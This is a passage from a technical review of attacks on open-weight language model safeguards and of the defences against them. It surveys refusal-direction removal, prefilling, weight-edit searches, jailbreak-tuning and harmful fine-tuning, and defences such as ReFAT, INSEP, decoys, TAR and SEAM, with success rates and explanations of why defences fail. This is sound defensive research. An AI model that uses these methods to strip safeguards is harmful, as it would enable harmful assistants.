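People who can't run a large model can rent access to a modified one. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) gives the price of one such subscription. The customer avoids nearly every term in the cost model, including the hardware, but gives up the privacy of a local machine, because the operator can keep records and refuse service. 商傳媒 reports that the start-up that launched the modified GLM-5.3 still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

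Anyone who buys or downloads a stranger's modified copy has to trust that the edit works, that it has not wrecked the model, and that nobody has added anything harmful. An attacker with a demanding task may prefer to make a private copy, or at least to repeat the checks. Some models, such as an obscure release or a company's leaked private fine-tune, have no public modified copy. Transfer could help in these cases, although for a fine-tune the parent model's direction might work without any mapping.

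## Training a model to keep refusing after a direction is removed

Direction removal works because ordinary refusal training leaves a signal that is easy to find and that the model depends on. A developer can try to change either property before releasing the weights. Some defences train the model to keep refusing when the direction is missing. Others spread the signal out or hide it behind a false one, and a recent defence called INSEP makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. Several of these defences cut the success rate of ordinary direction removal from above 80% to below 5%. They are much less effective against attackers who estimate the direction repeatedly, search over many edits or retrain the model. There is very little evidence on how well they work against a direction taken from another model.

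### Simulating the attack during training

Ordinary refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and leaves the model's activations intact, so the model can learn to rely on a single direction to refuse. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReFAT, which makes this harder by removing the refusal direction from the activations part of the time while training on the same kind of pairs. When the direction is removed, the model can match the refusal in its training data only by producing it another way. Training also moves the refusal direction, so ReFAT estimates it again every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

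Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, proposed a variant called DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random places. For each layer $l$, a random switch $Q_l$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A second switch, $M_{l,t}$, does the same for each token $t$ in that layer. The activation $h$ then becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

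The direction disappears only where both switches equal 1. With $p = 0.5$, this happens at about a quarter of positions, which change each time, so the model cannot rely on the direction being present in any particular layer or at any particular point in its reply. Xie and colleagues also began some training replies with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there.

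With the direction removed, the original Llama 3 8B answered 92.5% of harmful requests, while the version trained with DeepRefusal answered 0.2%. The training lowered the rate from 78.9% to zero in Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 trained on the same data without simulated removal still answered 77.7% under the attack, so most of the improvement came from the simulation. DeepRefusal also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 refused 20% of these with $p = 0$, 28.5% with $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% with $p = 1$.

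DeepRefusal worked best with a direction that Xie and colleagues computed once, before training. When they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, direction removal still succeeded on 75.8% of requests. This is surprising, because recomputing should better prepare the model for an attacker who estimates the direction on the finished model. But the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so much of the training may have taught the model to withstand the removal of directions that its refusals didn't depend on.

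Kuo and colleagues, whose attacks on hardened models appeared in the previous section, also proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It simulates an attack on the weights instead of the activations. Each training step contains an inner loop:

1. Estimate a refusal direction in every layer of the current model.
2. Make one edited copy per layer, with that layer's direction removed from its weights.
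3. Keep the copy in which a harmful reply has become most probable.
4. Work out which change to that copy's weights would make the harmful reply less probable, and apply the change to the original model.

The loss that training minimises is

$$-\gamma_1\log \mathrm{CE}(\tilde\theta;\,y^-)+\gamma_2\,\mathrm{CE}(\theta;\,y^+),$$

leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\tilde\theta$ for those of the edited copy, $y^-$ for a harmful reply and $y^+$ for a refusal. CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model finds a reply improbable. The two constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance between making the harmful reply improbable after the attack and keeping the refusal probable without it. The slope of $-\log \mathrm{CE}$ is $-1/\mathrm{CE}$, so the pressure on the model halves each time the cross-entropy doubles.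 This probably helps to prevent training from wrecking the model in pursuit of ever less probable harmful text.

ART reduced the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 49% in Gemma 3 1B. These reductions are useful, but an attacker who still gets answers to half or two thirds of harmful requests has little reason to give up. In Gemma, wrongful refusals of ordinary requests also rose from zero to 11%. ART alone did not reduce the success rate of harmful fine-tuning, which stayed at about 77%. Combining it with TAR, a defence designed to resist retraining, lowered that rate to 43%.

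A model that resists one form of direction removal may not resist others. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a publicly released version of Llama 3 8B trained with ReFAT. Removing the direction from its activations succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But an automated search over weight edits succeeded on 85.3%, almost as many as the 88.7% for the undefended model. The ReFAT model also answered only 60% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, while the original answered 95%.

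### Longer refusals and random aliases

If refusal has a compact signal because most refusals open with the same few words, a developer could try training the model on refusals written differently. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and then explains the ethical reasons. The team fine-tuned three small models on these replies and 5,711 ordinary conversations. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

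| Model | Original | Original, direction removed | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The attack also did more damage to the retrained models. After direction removal, 11% of the retrained Llama 2's replies were incoherent and it lost 4.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Llama 2 stayed fully coherent and lost less than one point. This would be expected if refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities, and it benefits the developer because the attacker ends up with a worse model.

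Abu Shairah and colleagues tested removing only one direction at a time. Their judge labeled replies only as safe or unsafe, so some of the replies counted as refusals may have been gibberish. An extended refusal also gives an overview of the harmful topic before declining, so someone has to check that the overview doesn't reveal harmful information.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, leaves the model's refusals as they are and changes how it represents them. The method, AMRA, needs no training. Suppose part of a layer adds a vector $y$ to the activations, and let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction. AMRA edits the weights so that this part adds

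$$y' = y + (\hat r\cdot y)(a-\hat r)$$

instead, where $a$ is a random vector called an alias. If $y$ was three units of $\hat r$ plus something perpendicular, $y'$ is three times $a$ plus the same perpendicular part. The refusal signal survives under another name. AMRA then adjusts the weights that read the activations later on, so that they respond to $a$ as they used to respond to $\hat r$. The full method replaces several directions at a time, and the adjustment is approximate.

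Applying the same change of coordinates throughout a model would not protect it, as with the rotated copies discussed earlier. AMRA is more likely to protect the model if the aliases differ from layer to layer, because removing any one direction would then leave most of the signal in place.

The results depended on the model. Truong used a refusal score that rises with a model's inclination to refuse. Removing the direction lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 in Llama 3 8B without AMRA and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked on the defended Gemma. AMRA also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%, a loss few developers would accept.

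### Decoys

A decoy defence leaves the refusal mechanism alone and gives the attacker something else to find. Muhamed and colleagues took over a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each now reads the activation's coordinate $a$ along the refusal direction and writes a push of size

$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

along a decoy direction perpendicular to it. The constants $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 for large negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. Harmful requests tend to have a large positive $a$ and so get a big push, while harmless ones get a much smaller one.

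Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by 3 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 30 along its own direction. The attacker's estimate then points almost entirely along the decoy direction. The square of its cosine with the refusal direction is $3^2/(3^2+30^2)$, or about 0.01, so removing the estimate removes about 1% of the refusal signal and leaves 99% intact.

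Random decoys reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85% to 72%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore optimised the decoy directions against a simulated attack, which lowered the rate to 1.8%. With settings tuned for each model, the rate was at most 8% in all six model families in their main comparison. One optimisation run took about two minutes on a single processor, while the trained defences took between one and fifteen hours.

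An attacker can respond by removing the decoy and estimating again. With the decoy gone, refusal may be the largest difference left. More decoys would force the attacker through more rounds, but each would be weaker. If the total strength is $B$, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, then $k$ equal decoys each have strength

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{k}},$$

so four decoys are each half as strong as one.

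Muhamed and colleagues ran this repeated attack for up to eight rounds against Llama 3 8B. In its worst round, the model with decoys answered 65% of harmful requests. The three other defences the team describes as strong did about as badly. The figure was 58% for RepBend, which reshapes activations during training, 60% for ReFAT, and 75% for circuit breakers, which train the model to divert the internal representations behind harmful replies. Eight rounds of estimation take little compute, and the model with decoys could still hold a reasonable conversation after them, so the attack had not simply made it incoherent.

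*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrupts the signal in one layer and repairs it in the next. An attacker who reads the activations between the two layers finds harmful and harmless requests closer together than they really are, while the rest of the model receives nearly the original activations. The team tested four Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with an automated search of 200 weight edits. Among edits that preserved ordinary behaviour, the lowest refusal rate averaged 16% for the undefended models and 72% for the defended ones. The search used its standard method of estimating directions, but an attacker who knew about the repair step might look for them elsewhere.

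### Reducing the separation itself

INSEP makes the two groups of requests overlap in the place where the attacker measures them. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, start from the coordinate of each request $x$ along the estimated refusal direction, $p(x)=h(x)\cdot\hat r$. The separability of harmful and harmless requests in a layer is

$$d=\frac{\left(\overline{p}_{\text{harmful}}-\overline{p}_{\text{harmless}}\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}(p)+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}(p)}.$$

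The score is large when the groups are far apart relative to their spread. Without the spread in the denominator, a model could lower its score just by shrinking all its activations.

In a middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the two averages started 2.13 apart and the standard deviation within each group was about 0.39. That gives $d \approx 2.13^2/(2\times0.39^2)$, or about 15. After INSEP's standard 150 training steps, the averages were about 0.09 apart and the standard deviation had grown to 1.33, so $d$ was about 0.002.

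The training focuses on the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to separate. Each step draws 128 requests of each kind and finds an axis that best separates the two groups relative to their spread. It then selects the 64 requests from each group that are most separable along this axis. Each group has about $10^{37}$ possible subsets of 64, but according to a proof sketch in the paper, the best 64 are always consecutive when the requests are sorted along the axis. Each group has only 65 such runs, which leaves 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of subsets to compare. The model trains on the best pair, and the next step draws new requests, so the selection adapts to whatever separation remains.

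A model trained only to reduce $d$ could do so by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Linear concept erasure does this deliberately, altering activations until no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. Brugere and colleagues argue that erasing refusal this way would remove the behaviour along with the signal. A model can refuse some requests and answer others because its later layers distinguish between them. If erasure removed the information those layers use, the model would have to either answer everything or refuse everything.

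INSEP therefore adds three terms to its loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_d\frac{d}{d_0}+\lambda_r\mathcal R+\lambda_c\mathcal C+\lambda_p\mathcal P.$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training, and the $\lambda$s are weights. $\mathcal R$ is low when the model gives the same refusals to harmful requests as the original did, and $\mathcal C$ is low when it gives the same answers to harmless ones. $\mathcal P$ is low when the model still refuses after someone forces its reply to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The team left out cases the original model got wrong, to avoid training its mistakes into the new one.

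The finished model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Along the direction an attacker would estimate, the chance that a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing. But the chance was still 0.999 along a different direction, chosen as the best linear separator.

An attacker might try removing that other direction, the best separator. Brugere and colleagues tried this on the defended model and measured a harm score of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for removing the usual direction (0.032). In the undefended model, removing the best separator gave 0.395 and removing the usual direction gave 0.540. The best separator seems to reflect what a request is about more than whether the model will refuse it, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

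### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. ReFAT, ART and AMRA defend against direction removal, and Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, are more general.

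Four of the five attacks edit the weights: ordinary direction removal, a version that also shifts the activations by a constant, the removal of many directions at once, and an automated search. The fifth, prefilling, forces the reply to begin with an agreeable opening. The team trained each defence on each model with three random seeds. They also ran three of the attacks with three samples of requests each, which gave 33 harm measurements for each combination of defence and model.

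They combined harm with quality in a composite score:

$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, directness is the share that address the request, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Taking the lowest of the three quality measures gives a low score to a model that writes gibberish, even if it rarely refuses.

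For Qwen2.5 7B with INSEP, average harm was 0.075, the lowest quality measure was 0.936 and there was no loss on MMLU, so the composite was 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. The undefended version scored 0.47. These are the averages across models:

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average of attacks | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
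| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP scored far higher than the other defences, and its score fell much less than most of theirs when the attacker could choose the best attack. ReFAT scored lower than no defence at all because models trained with it produced more harmful replies under attack than undefended models did. AMRA also scored lower than no defence, because the models edited with it often gave few useful replies, although they gave few harmful ones.

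Harm alone is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemma 2 2B, AMRA had an average harm score of 0.007, lower than INSEP's 0.060. But only 17% of the model's replies addressed the request, and it had lost half its MMLU score, so its composite score was 0.083. LAT reached a harm score of 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B by refusing 87% of harmless requests. Circuit breakers reached 0.011 on Mistral 7B, but more than a third of the replies were incoherent. On six of the eight models, some defence had lower harm than INSEP, but in every case the defended model had degraded badly.

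ART also failed in some cases where the model neither refused nor complied. In a sample of 500 harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B gave at least 163 evasive replies, typically saying that it did not understand but was happy to help. A search for stock apologies would count these replies as successful attacks. Brugere and colleagues followed up on all 163, and none led to a harmful answer.

Removing terms from INSEP's loss on Qwen2.5 7B showed the same problem. The full method had a composite score of 0.878 in this comparison, which fell to 0.705 without the separability term and to 0.798 without the term for refusals. Removing the term for helpful answers produced the lowest harm of the four versions but reduced the composite to 0.486. Choosing requests at random instead of adversarially had a much smaller effect, reducing the score to 0.856.

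### How far to trust INSEP's lead

Brugere and colleagues designed the winning defence, the benchmark and the score, so many small choices could have favoured their own method. They ran the other defences at default settings and had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the published descriptions. This doesn't make the results wrong, and a few of their checks went beyond what earlier studies had done.

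When the team tuned five defences on Qwen2.5 7B, trying 100 configurations, AMRA's best composite score among the leading candidates rose from 0.416 to 0.743, and circuit breakers' rose from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP stayed ahead with 0.949, although its other two leading candidates did worse than its default configuration. INSEP's first place therefore looks more certain than the size of its lead.

The poor result for ReFAT is hard to reconcile with the 4.4% that Muhamed and colleagues measured on the released version. The models, attacks and implementations all differed, so the benchmark is better evidence that ReFAT is difficult to reproduce than that it makes models less safe. The benchmark also leaves out DeepRefusal, extended refusals and both decoy defences, so INSEP has not been directly compared with some of the most promising alternatives.

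INSEP was weaker on some models and against some attackers. On Mistral 7B it scored 0.629, barely above ART's 0.614, and circuit breakers did slightly better under the worst attack. INSEP trains on the activations at the last token of a request, and when the attacker could choose among the last five tokens, worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five tokens reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

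The attacks mostly estimated directions from the same public collections of requests that INSEP had trained on, which might have made the defence look stronger than it is. In a check with a different collection, direction removal still produced much less harm on the defended Llama 3.2 1B (0.033) than on the original (0.489).

Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a direction against ordinary models, but no attacker in the benchmark did this against the defended model. It is an obvious next test because INSEP hides the difference between averages, and Brugere and colleagues list it among the attacks they did not try.

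They also excluded harmful fine-tuning from the benchmark, saying it barely distinguishes between defences. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. Every other defence also scored within 0.07 of the undefended model. INSEP therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can fine-tune the model, even briefly.

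### A direction from before the hardening

All the benchmark's weight edits used directions estimated on the defended model itself, so it cannot show whether INSEP would withstand a direction taken from another model, where transfer could save an attacker the most effort. The closest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who took the refusal direction from each undefended model, removed it from the hardened versions, and compared the result with removing each hardened model's own direction. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered.

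| Model | Defence | Own direction removed | Undefended model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 1.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Circuit breakers | 66.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | DeepRefusal | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Circuit breakers | 39.5 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Attacks on Llama 3 with circuit breakers almost always failed when they used a direction estimated on the hardened model, but succeeded on nearly half of the harmful requests when they used the direction from the original model. Apparently, the model still relied on the original direction, but circuit breakers kept the usual method from finding it. In Llama 2 with circuit breakers, the original direction worked much less well than the one estimated on the hardened model. DeepRefusal resisted the original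 direction in all three models, as expected, since its training had removed that direction thousands of times.

This transfer was easy because a hardened model is a fine-tune of the original, so the attacker needs no mapping between the two. Attackers would also seldom need it. If the undefended model is public, they can remove its refusals instead, unless they want some new ability that only the hardened version has. Truong makes the same point about AMRA, which developers are meant to apply before the first release. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker lacks the original. They also suggest that hosting sites could add decoys to models that other people have uploaded, but this would do little good where the unprotected weights are already circulating.

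If a developer keeps the undefended version private, an attacker would have to import a direction from an older or related model. AMRA should resist this fairly well, because its refusal signal no longer lies along the original direction. Decoys look more vulnerable, because Muhamed and colleagues found that in the middle layers of three models, the model still used the original direction to refuse, even though the attacker's estimate was nearly perpendicular to it. The decoys also respond mainly to harmful requests, so they might barely affect a mapping fitted on ordinary text. A good enough mapping could then recover the original direction, though none of these studies tried this.

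## Safeguards against retraining and the limits on them

INSEP and similar defences do little against an attacker who retrains the model, but other defences are designed to resist retraining. Some simulate the attack before release, some cause harmful training to break the model, and some slow training down. The best of them withstood hundreds of training steps in their designers' tests, but most did much worse when other researchers varied the attack. Direction removal, which involves no training, also worked against several of them.

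### Rehearsing the attack

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the attacker measures the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the harmful replies the attacker wants. The attacker then computes the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far they move.

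Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates this process while the developer still controls the model. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats four operations:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed at several points along the way.
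3. Work out which change to the attacked weights would make the safeguard hold better, and apply that change to the original model.
4. Correct the original model so that it still handles harmless text as before.

The third operation is an approximation. It treats the shift that the attack produced as fixed, although a different starting point would have led to a different shift. The objective is

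$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{T}\,\mathbb E_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal L_{T}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{R}\,\mathcal L_{R}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal L_T$ is high when the safeguard has failed, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between safety and usefulness. The second loss is

$$\mathcal L_{R}(\theta)=\mathrm{CE}(\theta;x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

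It keeps harmless text $x$ probable and the activations $h_\theta(x)$ close to their values before this training, $h_0(x)$. ART has the same structure but simulates direction removal instead of fine-tuning.

The choice of $\mathcal L_T$ matters greatly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. To protect dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all next tokens, which eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps. To protect refusals, they used a loss that is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful reply.

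TAR was much better at suppressing dangerous knowledge than at preserving refusals. In the knowledge experiment, the team trained Llama 3 8B to do badly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The original model scored 70.5%, and guessing would score 25%. Across up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model with an earlier safeguard called RMU recovered to 64.9%. In the refusal experiment, the attacked TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

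Both versions of TAR made the model less capable. Accuracy on subjects unrelated to biology fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, at least in economics, where it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% without restoring much of the biology knowledge.

TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. One kind of attack, which trained the model first on harmless text and then on biology, brought accuracy back to 58.7%. After the team added a short version of it to the simulations, the same kind of attack brought accuracy back to only 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch particular weaknesses, but an attack they haven't simulated may still succeed.

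### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, proposed SEAM, which lets the attacker train but makes the training ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful replies and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. A small step of harmful training, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the harmless loss to about

$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx \ell_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b.$$

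If the two gradients point in opposite directions, $g_h\cdot g_b$ is negative and the harmless loss goes up. Every step towards harmful replies then makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model towards this condition by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log \ell_h(\theta)+\alpha\,\ell_r(\theta)+\beta\cos(g_h,g_b).$$

The first term makes harmful replies less probable, so an attacker has to fine-tune the model more to restore them, which damages it more. The second term, in which $\ell_r$ is the loss on refusals, keeps the model stable. Without it, the model's general abilities fell almost to the level of guessing. The cosine in the third term makes fine-tuning damage the model, and without it the damage was small.

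Minimising the cosine exactly would require knowing how each gradient changes with every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is a table of about $5\times10^{19}$ numbers. SEAM avoids computing this table by taking the difference between the gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

In one test on Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful material and attacked it with seven others. The table shows harmfulness and average ability, both out of 100, after attacks at increasing learning rates.

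| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended: harm | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attacks left a model that could do very little, and the weakest attack in the table was more useful to the attacker. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30, and the weakest attack narrowly met that standard.

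Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's average ability score by less than one point, and harmless fine-tuning worked about as well as it did on the original model. The team acknowledges that an attacker might find a way to train for a harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

Two earlier defences, RepNoise and Booster, have more modest aims. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, which leaves less for harmful training to use. Booster searches for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. Wang and colleagues argue that neither stops a determined attacker, because following the harmful gradient still leads to harmful behaviour, given enough data or a high enough learning rate.

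Kuo and colleagues compared all four defences on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The undefended model then answered 76.6% of harmful requests. The rate was 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM, 71.8% with Booster and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM's result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' own test on mixed data, in which a fifth of the examples were harmful and SEAM kept harmfulness to 9.5 out of 100. Kuo and colleagues used a newer model, trained SEAM on different data and fine-tuned for 20 passes, any of which might explain the difference. A developer could not safely assume that Wang and colleagues' result would hold for a new model.

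### An edit that takes no training steps

Kuo and colleagues also tried direction removal on the hardened models. They used the search over 96 edits described earlier and counted a harmful reply from any edited copy as a success.

| Test set | Undefended, direction removed | SEAM, direction removed | TAR, no attack | TAR, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
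| AdvBench | 97% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR offered more, but how much more is unclear because the reported attack success rates differ. The paper elsewhere reports rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, apparently for the same search on the same model. In a further comparison with a different automated judge, direction removal succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests instead of 26%. TAR's resistance also varied between model families. Among models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the attack's success rate on BeaverTails was 16% for Llama and 26% for Qwen, but 76% for Gemma.

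TAR may appear resistant partly because it damaged the model. The TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.4% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM. Since guessing scores 25%, TAR had removed about half of the model's above-chance performance. A model this damaged will give fewer useful answers of any kind, including harmful ones. Direction removal changed these scores little, to 48.4% for TAR and 61.5% for SEAM.

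A small example shows how a model can resist training and still be open to an edit. Take an imaginary model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, both starting at zero. Let its harmful and harmless losses be

$$\ell_h=5+u-4v^2,\qquad \ell_b=1-2u.$$

At the start, the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the harmless one is (−2, 0), so they point in opposite directions, as SEAM intends. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient lowers $u$. At $u=-1$, the harmful loss has fallen from 5 to 4, but the harmless loss has risen from 1 to 3. Following the gradient never changes $v$, because the slope in that direction is zero at the start. An attacker who sets $v$ directly to 1 lowers the harmful loss to 1 without changing the harmless loss.

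Direction removal is a jump of this kind. The attacker finds the direction by comparing activations rather than by following the harmful gradient, and removing it can move the weights far in a single step. SEAM's trap constrains what happens when someone follows the gradient from the released weights. TAR's training covers the paths that its simulated attacks took. Neither objective includes the edited model, so the training doesn't ensure that it refuses.

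Kuo and colleagues point out that a model already has much of the knowledge an attacker wants, and that fine-tuning often serves only to remove refusals. Defences against fine-tuning tend to be designed as if the attacker had to teach the model something. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

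### Twenty-one models under their worst attacks

The defences do badly even against fine-tuning when the attacker can choose the method and settings. In the *TamperBench* search described earlier, which limited how much ability a model could lose, Hossain and colleagues pushed all 21 models above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale.

Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular jailbreak, was usually the most damaging attack. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, and a version that uses fewer resources by training only a small set of added weights averaged 0.81. Because these averages are so close, a defence that stopped only the strongest attack would give little protection.

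TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five hardened models, but the hardened model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. Part of the drop occurred because the TAR model wrote out its answers instead of giving the letter the test asked for, but grading by content raised the score only to 24%. The limit on how much ability an attack could remove was set relative to each model's own starting score, so attacks on the TAR model only had to preserve its already reduced ability.

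Because a defence might work better than its published checkpoints suggest, the team also applied seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models themselves. Booster and three others left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The other two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher.

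Several of these methods were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it. Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. The TAR version lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above under the full-strength attack, regardless of tuning.

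The weakened attack is a reasonable stand-in for accidental training on harmful data, though a poor one for a deliberate attempt to make a harmful assistant. A company that fine-tunes on customer conversations could easily include a few harmful examples without noticing, and Booster, if well tuned, might then preserve the model's refusals.

### Claimed and tested durability

These defences have tended to look much stronger in their designers' own tests than they are. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

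Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, concluded from several case studies that even testing such defences is "exceedingly difficult" and can easily mislead people about how durable the defences are. They found that the resistance of one method, TAR, to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on how the attacker's data happened to be shuffled.

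Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in a software library, which had been overriding their random seeds. As a result, their tests used shuffling orders that had already occurred in TAR's training. They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of the material they were trying to suppress, which had left the model open to certain prompts. Neither mistake was obvious, and it took an outside team to expose them. Tamirisa and colleagues corrected both and reported that the new models held up consistently for 500 steps, with more variable results after that.

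The delay was much shorter in a later test. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suppressed biological knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B with ten earlier methods, then retrained each resulting model at five learning rates. The table shows how many retraining steps some of these models took to reach 60% on the biology questions.

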